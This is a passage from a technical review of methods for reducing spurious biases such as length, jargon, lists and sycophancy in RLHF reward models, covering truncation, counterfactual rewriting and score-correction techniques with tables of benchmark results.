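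Shen and colleagues tried to improve these results with an early form of paraphrase augmentation. They used a program to make five versions of each pair by replacing words in the responses with synonyms, then trained on one version that differed strongly from the others instead of the original. The human label was therefore applied to texts the annotator had never seen. Combined with a method that averages the scores of similar responses, this raised the two results to 57.3% and 54.1%. The synonyms contributed 1.7 and 0.9 points of those gains. Accuracy on ordinary preference pairs rose only from 75.6% to 75.9%, so a standard test would not have shown either the problem or the improvement.

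Training on examples in the benchmark's own format worked better, reaching 64.2% and 62.9%. This is a form of re-pairing across prompts chosen to be similar. Human raters also found the answers of a policy trained with such a reward model more useful, with an average score of 57.8% against 50.9%, though no more relevant and hardly more accurate.

### Three ways to shorten a pair

Truncation here means cutting off the end of each response, whereas Singhal and colleagues use the word for dropping whole preference pairs based on confidence.

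| Cut | Tokens left | Length ratio | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 and 200 | 1.5 | None |
| Half of each response | 150 and 100 | 1.5 | 50% and 50% |
| Both to 150 tokens | 150 and 150 | 1 | 50% and 25% |
| Both to the shorter length | 200 and 200 | 1 | 33% and none |

Halving both responses keeps their length ratio, so a reward model can still learn to prefer the longer one, and may even learn a stronger preference. Suppose the responses in every pair differ by 100 tokens, the longer one wins 60% of the time, and the model scores responses only by counting tokens. Trained on the full texts, it learns a reward gap of 0.41 for a 100-token difference, but trained on the halved texts, it learns the same gap for a 50-token difference. If the model trained on halved texts then scores full responses, the gap doubles to 0.81, which corresponds to a 69% probability that the longer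 one wins.

The other two cuts hide the difference in length but treat the responses unequally. Cutting to the shorter response's length leaves that response complete but breaks off the longer one, perhaps mid-sentence. If people usually chose the longer response, a broken-off ending then predicts that a response was chosen, and the model can learn this new spurious feature.

All three cuts can also remove the reason a response was chosen. Suppose a user asks about taking two medicines together. The 300-token response explains both and warns in its last 40 tokens that the combination is dangerous. The 200-token response explains them more clearly but contains no warning. The person chooses the longer response because of the warning. Every cut in the table deletes the warning, so the rejected response is now the better one, but the label stays the same. If the reward model correctly scores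 the clearer explanation 1 point higher, training pushes the scores toward the wrong order with a strength of 0.73. The same problem occurs when a long calculation gives its correct result only in the last line.

### How much of the preference is visible early?

Despite this risk, reward models can learn a lot from the openings of responses. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B reward models on only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in each response, then tested them on the full responses in RewardBench. The table gives total scores in per cent.

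| Training data | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow, another public collection | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Reward models trained on half of each response matched or nearly matched those trained on full responses. Results were similar for DPO with Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork pairs. The length-controlled win rate rose from 21.5% before training to 24.9% with full responses and 25.2% with half of each. With a quarter of each response it was 21.1%, no better than before training.

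Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal in preference data is concentrated in the early tokens. However, the totals are less stable than they look, because accuracy in individual categories varied widely. With the Skywork responses truncated to 40%, accuracy fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on Chat but rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on Reasoning. With RLHFlow, Reasoning accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7% when responses were truncated to 50%, then fell to 57.2% at 25%. Some of these swings may come from the answer formats that Wu and colleagues found in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, since a model trained without the ends of responses could easily learn to treat those formats differently.

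SHP is the most relevant dataset for human judgement, because people wrote the comments and cast the votes. Keeping only the first quarter of each comment lowered accuracy by just 3 points. But if a Reddit voter stops reading after the first paragraph, that paragraph can predict the vote. The cuts were also proportional, so the longer response stayed longer and a reward model could still use length as a cue. The results show that early text is enough to predict many labels, but not that people decided early or that the later text gave no additional reasons to prefer a response.

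A later study, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), measured the early signal without labelling shortened texts. It trained models on full pairs but added two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. One makes the score after each token predict the final score, and the other keeps neighbouring scores close. The score at the halfway point is therefore a forecast of the whole response's score. The next table gives the accuracy of models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

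| Dataset | Ordinary model, full response | Ordinary model, first half | With the penalties, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 72.2% | 53.3% | 66.1% |
| Skywork | 92.6% | 53.4% | 84.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 81.1% | 52.6% | 76.1% |

The ordinary models were close to guessing at the halfway point because their training did not determine how partial responses should be scored. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) had already proved that a reward model trained only on complete responses may score partial ones arbitrarily. With the penalties, the first half of a response supplied about 82% of the advantage over guessing on Skywork and UltraFeedback, and 72% on Anthropic's human-labelled data. The first half therefore carries real signal, but the second half also matters, most of all for the human labels in this comparison.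 Nikulkov also found that the score often jumps at the end of a response, since a mistake or a correction can still follow until then.

### Is it the early text or the equal length?

If the improvement came mainly from early text, cutting each response to a fraction of its own length should work about as well as cutting both to the same length. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with DPO in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Their method, POET, cuts both responses to the length of the shorter one. The table shows length-controlled win rates for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback.

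| Share kept | Of each response's own length | Of the shorter response's length |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.9% | 24.7% |
| 75% | 16.2% | 26.7% |
| 50% | 17.2% | 24.9% |
| 25% | 14.1% | 23.5% |

Equal length made the larger difference at every cut, and results from two rival methods support this. SamPO, which compares equal numbers of tokens drawn at random from the two responses, removes the length advantage without favouring the opening and reached 22.4%. D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight but doesn't equalise length, reached only 15.1%. For DPO, most of POET's gain therefore seems to come from removing a length bias. With SimPO, a related method that already averages over length, SamPO did not help, but POET still raised the win rate from 20.0% to 24.2%. The resulting policy also wrote longer responses.

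POET's gains were less clear for stronger starting models. With DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the plain win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of technical problems, the win rate fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Truncation can help a great deal when the first words are enough to judge a response, as with refusals, which are usually recognisable from their opening sentence. After training on pairs labelled for safety, the Mistral model responded safely to 82.1% of harmful requests with truncation, compared with 45.2% after ordinary DPO.

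### How often does the label still fit?

Xiao and colleagues estimated how often the original ranking holds after they shorten one response. They had a language model complete the shortened response and a reward model compare the result with the other, uncut response. The ranking held in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases in three settings. In a separate test with SimPO, POET lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.8 points in a setting where 93.8% of rankings held, and raised it by 2.0 and 2.9 points where at least 98.5% held. A few per cent of wrong labels may therefore be enough to cancel the benefit, although the settings also differed in the quality gap between the two responses.

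This check is more lenient than it seems. In the example of the two medicines, the language model might write a new warning, and the reward model would then confirm the old label. But POET trains on the shortened text, which has no warning. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit tasks where the end of the response decides whether it is right, such as mathematics problems.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, took the openings of paired responses in Anthropic's data and asked GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, in place of human judges, which opening was better on its own. The models' answers matched the original label in less than 45% of cases when the openings were 5 tokens long and less than 65% when they were 50. The first figure means little because five tokens are only a few words, but the second suggests that a label for a full response is often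 a poor label for its first few sentences.

Their remedy is to keep a shortened pair only if a reward model trained on full responses ranks it the same way the person did. The remaining pairs get more weight when that model is more confident, so a score gap of 2 gives a weight of 2.7 and a gap of 0.2 gives 1.5. This filter would probably discard the medicine pair once the warning was gone. Like DORM's reweighting, it would also work against people whose preferences differ from the reward model's rankings.

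## Can rewriting responses isolate a single bias?

Developers who paraphrase or truncate responses keep the annotator's label. In *counterfactual augmentation*, a language model rewrites a response to change one feature, such as its length or use of jargon, and developers can use a rule to label the new pair.

If a response and its rewrite differed only in jargon, the pair would teach the reward model only about jargon, because the features they share cancel out. The designer still has to decide how to label the pair. Labeling it a tie would teach the model to ignore jargon, while marking the version with jargon as rejected would teach the model to penalize it.

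### Rewriting the rejected response

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how often people and reward models prefer five features of language models' writing, and their debiasing method treated all five as flaws. For each feature, they looked in the Skywork training data for pairs in which neither response had it. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, for example by making the text wordier, vaguer or more flattering, and the rewritten response kept its "rejected" label.

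The team made 1,000 such pairs each for length and vagueness, 750 each for lists and jargon, and 500 for sycophancy. For lists and jargon, it added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the new data from differing too much from normal conversations. It then trained the four Skywork reward models further on each set.

The share of test pairs on which the models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, averaged over the five features. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The table shows the changes for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

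| Feature | How often the models preferred the version with more of it | How often they disagreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | -29.8 (-43.2 to -16.5) | -22.7 (-36.0 to -9.4) |
| Jargon | -25.8 (-39.1 to -12.5) | -17.0 (-31.1 to -2.9) |
| Length | -15.2 (-29.7 to -0.7) | -3.4 (-17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | -7.9 (-22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (-11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | -10.0 (-20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (-5.4 to 14.9) |

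Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The intervals may be too wide because they treat the scores before and after training as independent samples, even though the models scored the same pairs both times.

The result for length shows why the two columns can diverge. After training, the models preferred the longer version in about 45% of pairs, much closer to the human rate of 34%, but their preference often changed on pairs where it had already matched the human majority. If every change went against the longer version, about 9 of every 15 changes agreed with the human majority. For jargon, the same calculation gives about 21 of every 26.

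Training on length, jargon and vagueness at once, with 500 pairs for each, also reduced disagreement, by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points respectively. RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9 points.

### Why a one-sided label overshoots

Disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models chose lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often. Afterwards they chose the list in only about 80% of pairs, down from 89.5%. By the same calculation as before, about 7 of every 10 changed verdicts on lists went against the human majority. The samples are so small that chance could explain both increases, but the labels do push the models in this direction.

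Suppose a reward model scores a chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, and adding jargon raises the rejected one to 1.8. The gap is now 0.2, so training pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.45. Once the model gives jargon no weight, the gap is back to 1, but training still pushes with a strength of 0.27. If the model then subtracts a full point for jargon, the gap is 2 and the strength is still 0.12. It never reaches zero, and no rewritten pair pushes the model back toward rewarding jargon, because the rewritten response is always labeled as the rejected one.

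The ordinary examples can't fully offset the new pairs. In the data for lists, 750 of 1,000 examples are new pairs in which the list loses. Even if each of the other 250 had a list in just one response and that response always won, lists would win only 25% of the time, whereas people in the test preferred them about 90% of the time. The models kept most of their preference for lists, probably because the extra training was short, so the final strength of the preference depends on when the developer stops training.

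Labeling some pairs in each direction would keep the reward gap from growing indefinitely. If two versions differ only in jargon and people prefer the one with jargon 20.9% of the time, a developer could mark that version as chosen in 20.9% of the new pairs. Training would then settle at a reward gap of $\ln(0.209/0.791) \approx -1.33$, a penalty that matches people's dislike of jargon. Labeling the pairs as ties would instead bring the gap to zero, which would be too lenient on jargon and too strict on lists. Either approach needs two versions of the same response. Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs match a rewritten response with a different one, so the original difference in quality also affects what the model learns.

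### Rewriting for quality instead of bias

A designer can also list the qualities a good answer should have, without naming any biases. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, CROME, starts from about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For each prompt, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lists five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, along with what raises or lowers each one. It then rewrites the chosen response to be worse, and the rejected response to be better, on one attribute at a time.

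For a prompt requesting a table of two potential causes of global warming, Gemini named the attributes accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. The less accurate version of the chosen response states that greenhouse gases warm the planet because they "make the sky brighter".

| Responses compared | Label |
|---|---|
| The chosen response and a degraded version of it | The original wins |
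| The rejected response and an improved version of it | The improved version wins |
| Two answers to the same prompt, now set against an unrelated prompt | Tie |

The rewritten text is rejected in the first row and preferred in the second. If both kinds of pair are about equally common, traces of Gemini's style do not predict the label. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, by contrast, the rewritten text is always rejected, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's rewriting style along with the intended feature. Their test would not reveal this, because both versions in each test pair are rewrites.

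The ties are meant to correct for features that change along with an attribute. For example, a more complete answer is usually longer, so length helps to predict the winner in pairs about completeness. A tie between the same two answers under an unrelated prompt teaches the model that length alone doesn't make an answer better. Ties hardly helped RRM, the method that shuffles responses between prompts, but they improved CROME, probably because CROME lacks RRM's pairs of on-topic and off-topic responses.

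As in RRM, the team kept only new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was unsure or wrong. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the size of the original, so roughly 70% of the labels come from rules. The rest come from GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback, so no label reflects a person's choice.

The next table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. The pairwise models read both responses together, while the Bradley-Terry models score each one separately. Srivastava and colleagues had to reconstruct reWordBench, which is Wu and colleagues' test with edited prompts and responses.

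| Test | Pairwise: ordinary | RRM | CROME | Bradley-Terry: ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Chat Hard | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
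| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |

CROME's largest gain over RRM is on Safety, in both formats. It is slightly less accurate than the other two on held-out pairs from the original data, so the added labels moved its preferences slightly away from the original labels.

Some of the gain may come from Gemini's knowledge of what makes an answer safe or correct, which reaches the reward model through the rewrites. With rewrites from Gemma 3 27B, an open model, pairwise accuracy was 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. These scores are still higher than RRM's, and Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that the method adds something beyond the rewriting model's knowledge. But the advantage over RRM on RewardBench was only about half as large as with Gemini. The study doesn't test whether having Gemini label more ordinary pairs would have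 worked as well.

The team then used the pairwise models for best-of-N sampling on the 2,985 RewardBench prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. At N = 32, GPT-4 preferred CROME's selection in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%, with ties in the rest. Against RRM, the result was 45.5% to 22.0%. GPT-4 was instructed to focus on content over style, formatting, length and politeness, so it judged quality by much the same standard as CROME. CROME also selected correct solutions more often on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

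On WildGuardTest, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, the responses CROME selected from 32 candidates complied with 39.4% of harmful requests, compared with 42.1% for the ordinary model and 41.7% for RRM. The selected responses refused about 6% of harmless requests with each model. Choosing from more candidates made the results less safe with all three reward models. With two candidates, CROME's selections complied with 32.2% of harmful requests.

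Srivastava and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect robustness. In a simplified model, the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes one quality and leaves every spurious feature unchanged, so these features cancel out. The team added ties because real rewrites don't meet this condition.

CROME also leaves the designer to decide what counts as bias. The paper lists formatting among its examples of spurious features, but in the global-warming example Gemini counted format as a quality and gave it 15% of the total importance. Counting format makes sense when the user asks for a table, and a separate list for each prompt allows for such cases. But Gemini chooses the attributes, and its choices may not match what people care about. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the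 conference version that the attributes are the ones the language model considers relevant.

### Separating length from content

Longer answers usually contain more content, so it is hard to tell whether a reward model scores them highly for their length or their content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, tried to separate the two by having GPT-4o-mini rewrite responses. Some rewrites change the length but are meant to keep the content the same, for example by adding or removing filler and repetition. Others keep a similar length but change the content, for example by dropping details or replacing facts.

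The team sampled 50,000 pairs from the RLHFlow collection in which the chosen response was clearly longer, and generated about 945,000 new comparisons. It discarded the original labels and had a reward model score the responses. For example, the model might give a long response A a score of 2.0 and a short response B a score of 1.5. It would then score versions of A cut to B's length and versions of B lengthened to match A. If its preference reversed in more than half of these comparisons, the team concluded that the model had preferred A for its length. The team reached this conclusion for 47.4% of pairs.

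This test produces two sets of training pairs. The first contains 198,778 reversed comparisons, such as a shortened A against B, with B marked as chosen. The second contains 213,699 pairs, each comparing an original response with a version of similar length but altered content, with the original always marked as chosen.

None of these labels comes from the original annotators. The first set copies the scoring model's ranking of the length-matched texts, and the second follows a rule. The scores are a weak basis for labels because it is unclear what they reflect. The paper calls the scoring model OpenLLaMA-3B, the same name it uses for the base language model before any preference training.

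A reversal can also result from lost content. If GPT-4o-mini cuts a 300-token answer to 120 tokens, it may remove the point that made the answer better. The scoring model would then be correct to rank the full version higher and to reverse that ranking after the cut. The method would still count the reversal as length bias and train on the result.

The next table shows how the reward models performed on RewardBench and on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the much shorter response. The team reimplemented ODIN, which trains separate outputs for quality and length.

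| Reward model | RewardBench | Shorter response correctly preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| Base language model trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| Existing reward model trained further on the new pairs | 50.6% | 49.3% |

The existing model strongly preferred longer responses, and full training on the new pairs removed that preference. When the team trained only a small set of added weights, the model still preferred longer responses and scored 24.8% on the second test. But guessing gives 50% on both tests, so the debiased models performed no better than chance. The team describes general performance as intact, which is true only because the starting model also performed at chance.

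The policies trained with these reward models did better than this suggests. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, their length-controlled win rates were 36% and 37%, versus 19% with the existing reward model. Their plain win rates also rose, from 28% to 31% and 33%, although their responses were only about half as long. ODIN's policy wrote equally short responses and won 11%. Random scores would probably not have halved the length, so the reward models must have learned something from the new pairs that neither test measured. Against the stronger Llama 3 8B, the plain win rate rose only from 3.4% to 4.4%.

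### What else does a rewrite change?

The papers' examples show how hard it is to change one feature alone. In Kim and colleagues' example of length rewriting, the original answer, about a singer's albums, opens with "You're right". The longer versions open with phrases such as "You're absolutely right" and call the singer's long career fascinating or remarkable. A reward model trained on these rewrites would learn about flattery as well as length.

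This method also defines similar length loosely. Kim and colleagues sort responses into five length bands and treat all responses in a band as equally long. One band runs from 98 to 204 tokens, so one response in a pair can be twice as long as the other.

Changing an answer's content doesn't always make it worse, although the labels assume it does. One rewrite of the answer about the singer correctly adds two hit songs and the albums they came from. Under the rule, this more informative version is labeled worse than the original.

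Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make responses longer and change nothing else, but in their illustration, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise also gains a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, a reference to cortisol and a hedge. Their example of vagueness compares a prose answer with a series of short points under headings. Reward models strongly favour lists, so the layout may explain some of their apparent preference for vagueness.

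Rewriting twice partly corrects for this. Bharadwaj and colleagues took the technique from an earlier method called RATE and used it for their test pairs. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any text that GPT-4o has polished, and 0.3 for jargon. GPT-4o's jargon-filled rewrite of a response then scores 0.8 higher than the original, mostly because of the polish. If GPT-4o rewrites that version to remove the jargon, both rewrites are polished, and their scores differ by 0.3.

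This works only if the second pass adds no further polish, because the plain version has gone through GPT-4o twice and the jargon version once. If each pass added 0.5 to the score, the measured difference would be -0.2, and jargon would appear to lower the score. A second rewrite also can't remove side effects tied to the feature itself. If adding jargon lengthens a text and removing it shortens the text, the two versions still differ in length.

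Srivastava and colleagues used a related idea in training, where a language model rewrites the rejected response to keep its style but match the chosen response's content, and the two are treated as a tie. This variant of CROME did best on reWordBench, although they found that the content did not match perfectly.

### Who checked the labels?

The checks on the training pairs were largely automatic. In CROME, a language model checks whether each rewrite changed only the intended attribute. In the global-warming example, it rejected one of ten rewrites but accepted a deliberately wordy one that contradicts itself, first stating that cleared land reflects less sunlight and then attributing the warming to reflected sunlight. The edit was supposed to change only conciseness, but it also made the answer less accurate.

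Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise whether two texts have the same content. They trained it on the rewrites, which they labelled on the assumption that GPT-4o-mini had followed its instructions. They then used it to filter the same rewrites, and it removed less than 1% of them. It could detect a rewrite that looked unusual for its type, but not a mistake that GPT-4o-mini made regularly.

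None of the three studies reports having people compare the new training pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues did have people judge their test pairs, which is how they found the overcorrection. The other two studies didn't measure how much people like each feature, so a similar problem could have gone unnoticed. Kim and colleagues' Chatbot Arena test uses human votes, but only those in which the shorter response won, so a reward model that always chose the shorter response would get a perfect score.

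A human check doesn't have to be expensive. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 300 crowdworker judgements for each feature they tested this way, at one dollar each. For a similar sum, a developer could have people compare the responses in a sample of the rewritten pairs before training and see how often their choices match the rule.

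## Can a bias be subtracted from the scores instead?

A developer can leave every preference pair as it is and correct the reward model's score instead. Some methods subtract an amount for length after training, while others separate length from quality during training.

### Splitting a score into quality and length

These methods treat a score as the sum of two parts:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(\ell)$$

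Here $\ell$ is the length of the response, $q$ its quality and $b$ a bonus that depends only on length. The developer sees only the total and has to estimate $b$. The simplest estimate is how scores change with length across many responses. Suppose scores rise by 0.2 points per 100 tokens, and the reward model has scored two responses to the same prompt.

| | Longer response | Shorter response |
|---|---|---|
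| Length in tokens | 400 | 150 |
| Original score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Estimated length bonus | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Corrected score | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The longer response led by 0.3 points and now trails by 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that it is preferred falls from 57% to 45%.

Reweighting the training pairs can have exactly the same effect. In a perfectly fitted reward model, the score gap equals the logarithm of the odds that people choose the longer response. If the developer multiplies a pair's weight by $\omega$ whenever the longer response won, the gap changes by $\ln \omega$. Setting $\omega = e^{-0.002\,\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the number of extra tokens in the longer response, and retraining lowers that response's lead by 0.2 points per 100 extra tokens. With 250 extra tokens, $\omega$ is 0.61 and the lead falls by 0.5, as in the table. Subtracting the trend therefore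 discounts the choices of people who preferred longer responses just as reweighting does, although every pair keeps its full weight in training.

Subtraction is equivalent to reweighting the pairs only with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to learn the true odds. In practice, a model retrained on reweighted pairs may learn other differences between the responses, while subtraction can use only what the original model has already learned. If that is little besides length, as Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, the corrected scores are mostly noise. Subtracting a length bonus also never changes the order of two equally long responses. Nor does it add evidence about what people like, as new human comparisons of counterfactual pairs would.

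### Estimating the trend after training

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the length bonus from a finished reward model's scores, without labels or retraining. For each length, the method takes a fixed share of the scored responses, those closest in length, and fits a straight line to their scores, weighting the closest most heavily. The line's height at that length is the estimated bonus. The method then repeats the fit three times, giving less weight to responses far from the line so that unusual scores have little influence. Because each length gets its own line, the overall trend can bend. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

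The team tested this local regression and three alternatives on 33 public reward models. The table shows the change in RewardBench score in percentage points.

| Correction | Average | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty of 0.001 per character | +2.18 | +5.97 | -1.76 |
| Average score at similar lengths | +2.29 | +8.34 | -2.73 |
| Local regression | +2.93 | +9.01 | -1.03 |
| Fixed penalty, then local regression | +3.11 | +9.22 | -1.02 |

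Local regression made only 5 of the 33 models worse. It reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21. A fixed penalty is hard to set because reward models use different scales. One model's scores run from about -1,000 to 1,000, so a penalty of 0.001 per character makes no difference. In another model, which had almost no length bias, the same penalty created a preference for short responses.

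Some of the improvement arises because the benchmark's correct answers are often the shorter ones. Huang and colleagues note that always choosing the shorter response is right in 60% of RewardBench's pairs, and in 90% of those in Chat Hard, so almost any push towards short responses helps. Subtracting 1.4 times the fitted trend, which makes the models prefer short responses, worked slightly better than subtracting it once.

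RM-Bench is a stricter test because its correct and incorrect answers both come in all three styles. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) applied local regression to two public reward models and measured their accuracy (%) before and after.

| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 86.7 → 69.5 | 45.7 → 67.0 | 68.0 → 68.9 |
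| FsfairX, based on Llama 3 8B | 88.4 → 59.6 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 71.3 → 71.3 |

The correction moved errors from the Hard comparisons to the Easy ones. FsfairX became more accurate when the correct answer was the plainer one than when it was the more elaborate one, so its bias had reversed.

One possible cause is that the trend combines responses to different prompts, whose scores are not comparable. Suppose essays average 600 tokens and a score of 3, short factual answers average 100 tokens and a score of 1, and length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. The fitted trend is still 0.4 points per 100 tokens. Subtracting it would penalise the longer of two essays on the same prompt, even though its length had not raised its score. In a best-of-N test, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that the correction nearly eliminated the correlation with length across prompts but slightly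 increased it within prompts.

Correcting the scores can also change the training data. Huang and colleagues used corrected scores to pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, then trained on these pairs with DPO. For Llama 3 8B with FsfairX, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.8% to 51.4% and shortened the average response from 2,404 to 1,867 characters. They did not report plain win rates for this experiment. In a similar experiment with two policies and two reward models, Shinoda and colleagues found that local regression raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations but lowered the plain win rate in three, by up to 7 points.

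### Separating length during training

An earlier method, *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), gives the reward model one output for quality and another for length. The model trains on unchanged preference pairs, with a Bradley-Terry loss on the sum of the two outputs. A penalty pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards zero and the length output's correlation with length towards one. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the quality output.

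This works partly as implicit reweighting. Suppose the length output puts the longer response 0.5 points ahead, and the quality output still scores the two responses equally. The pair then trains the quality output with a strength of 0.38 if the person chose the longer response and 0.62 if they chose the shorter one. The ratio is 0.61, the same discount as in the reweighting example above.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a small model for the length part of the score alongside the main model. They added random noise to the small model's input to blur the meaning of the words, so that it would learn mainly simple patterns such as length. After training, they kept only the main model.

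ODIN's penalty measures how well a straight line relates score to length, but the real relation can be curved. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, introduce FiMi-RM, which learns the curve first. The team trained an ordinary reward model on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A small network that sees only a response's length then learned to predict the score. In the last stage, the two models took turns training, eight steps at a time. The network kept updating its curve $\hat b$, while the reward model trained on the human pairs with the loss

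$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \big|\rho(r,\hat b)\big|$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores and the curve within a batch of examples.

The fitted curve rises steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes dips. Subtracting a straight line would therefore keep penalising extra length in long responses, where it no longer raises the reward. But the steep part may not all be bias, because ten-token answers are often incomplete.

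The next table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human choice on held-out pairs, in per cent.

| Reward model | All pairs | Person chose the longer response | Person chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
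| Gemma 2 9B, ODIN | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

People chose the longer response in 58% of these pairs. Out of every 100 choices, FiMi-RM's version of Qwen predicted about four more correctly where the person preferred the shorter response, and about four fewer where the person preferred the longer one. The correction made the reward model about equally accurate on both groups, but hardly changed its overall accuracy.

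The effect on policies was clearer. With DPO on Qwen, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's in 67.3% of comparisons, up from 61.7% with the ordinary reward model, although the answers shrank from 254 to 174 tokens. The plain win rate also rose with Gemma and with best-of-8 sampling.

For DPO, Zhao and colleagues replaced the human labels on 8,000 pairs with each reward model's rankings. If the reward models were as accurate on these pairs as on the held-out ones, their rankings reversed about 30% of the human choices. The method trains the reward model on the unaltered human labels, but it trains the policy only on the reward model's rankings.

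### Removing length from the model's internal representation

A correction can also act on the reward model's internal representation of a response, the list of numbers from which it calculates the score. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) aim to reduce the mutual information between this representation and the response's length, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Unlike a correlation, it also captures curved relations.

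Their method, DIR, trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. For each pair $i$, the classifier reads the difference $h_i$ between the representations of the chosen and rejected responses and predicts $a_i$, which records whether the chosen one is longer. The reward model's loss includes a penalty that averages the following quantity over a batch of $B$ pairs:

$$\log p(a_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log p(a_j \mid h_i)$$

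Here $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns. The first term measures how well the classifier predicts the right answer for the pair, and the second measures how well the same prediction fits pairs in general. If the chosen response is longer in half of the batch and the classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.10. If the classifier can only guess, the penalty is zero. The reward model can therefore lower its loss by making the longer response harder to recognise.

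Li and colleagues trained on the Skywork pairs, in which the chosen texts averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707. An ordinary reward model's scores on RM-Bench still had a correlation of 0.533 with length. They conclude that the standard loss itself tends to produce a preference for length, even without an explicit one in the data.

The averages only weakly support that conclusion. A few very long rejected texts could raise the rejected average even if the longer response was chosen in most pairs. The correlation may also partly reflect a preference for lists, since Skywork's labels favour lists and many of RM-Bench's longer answers contain them.

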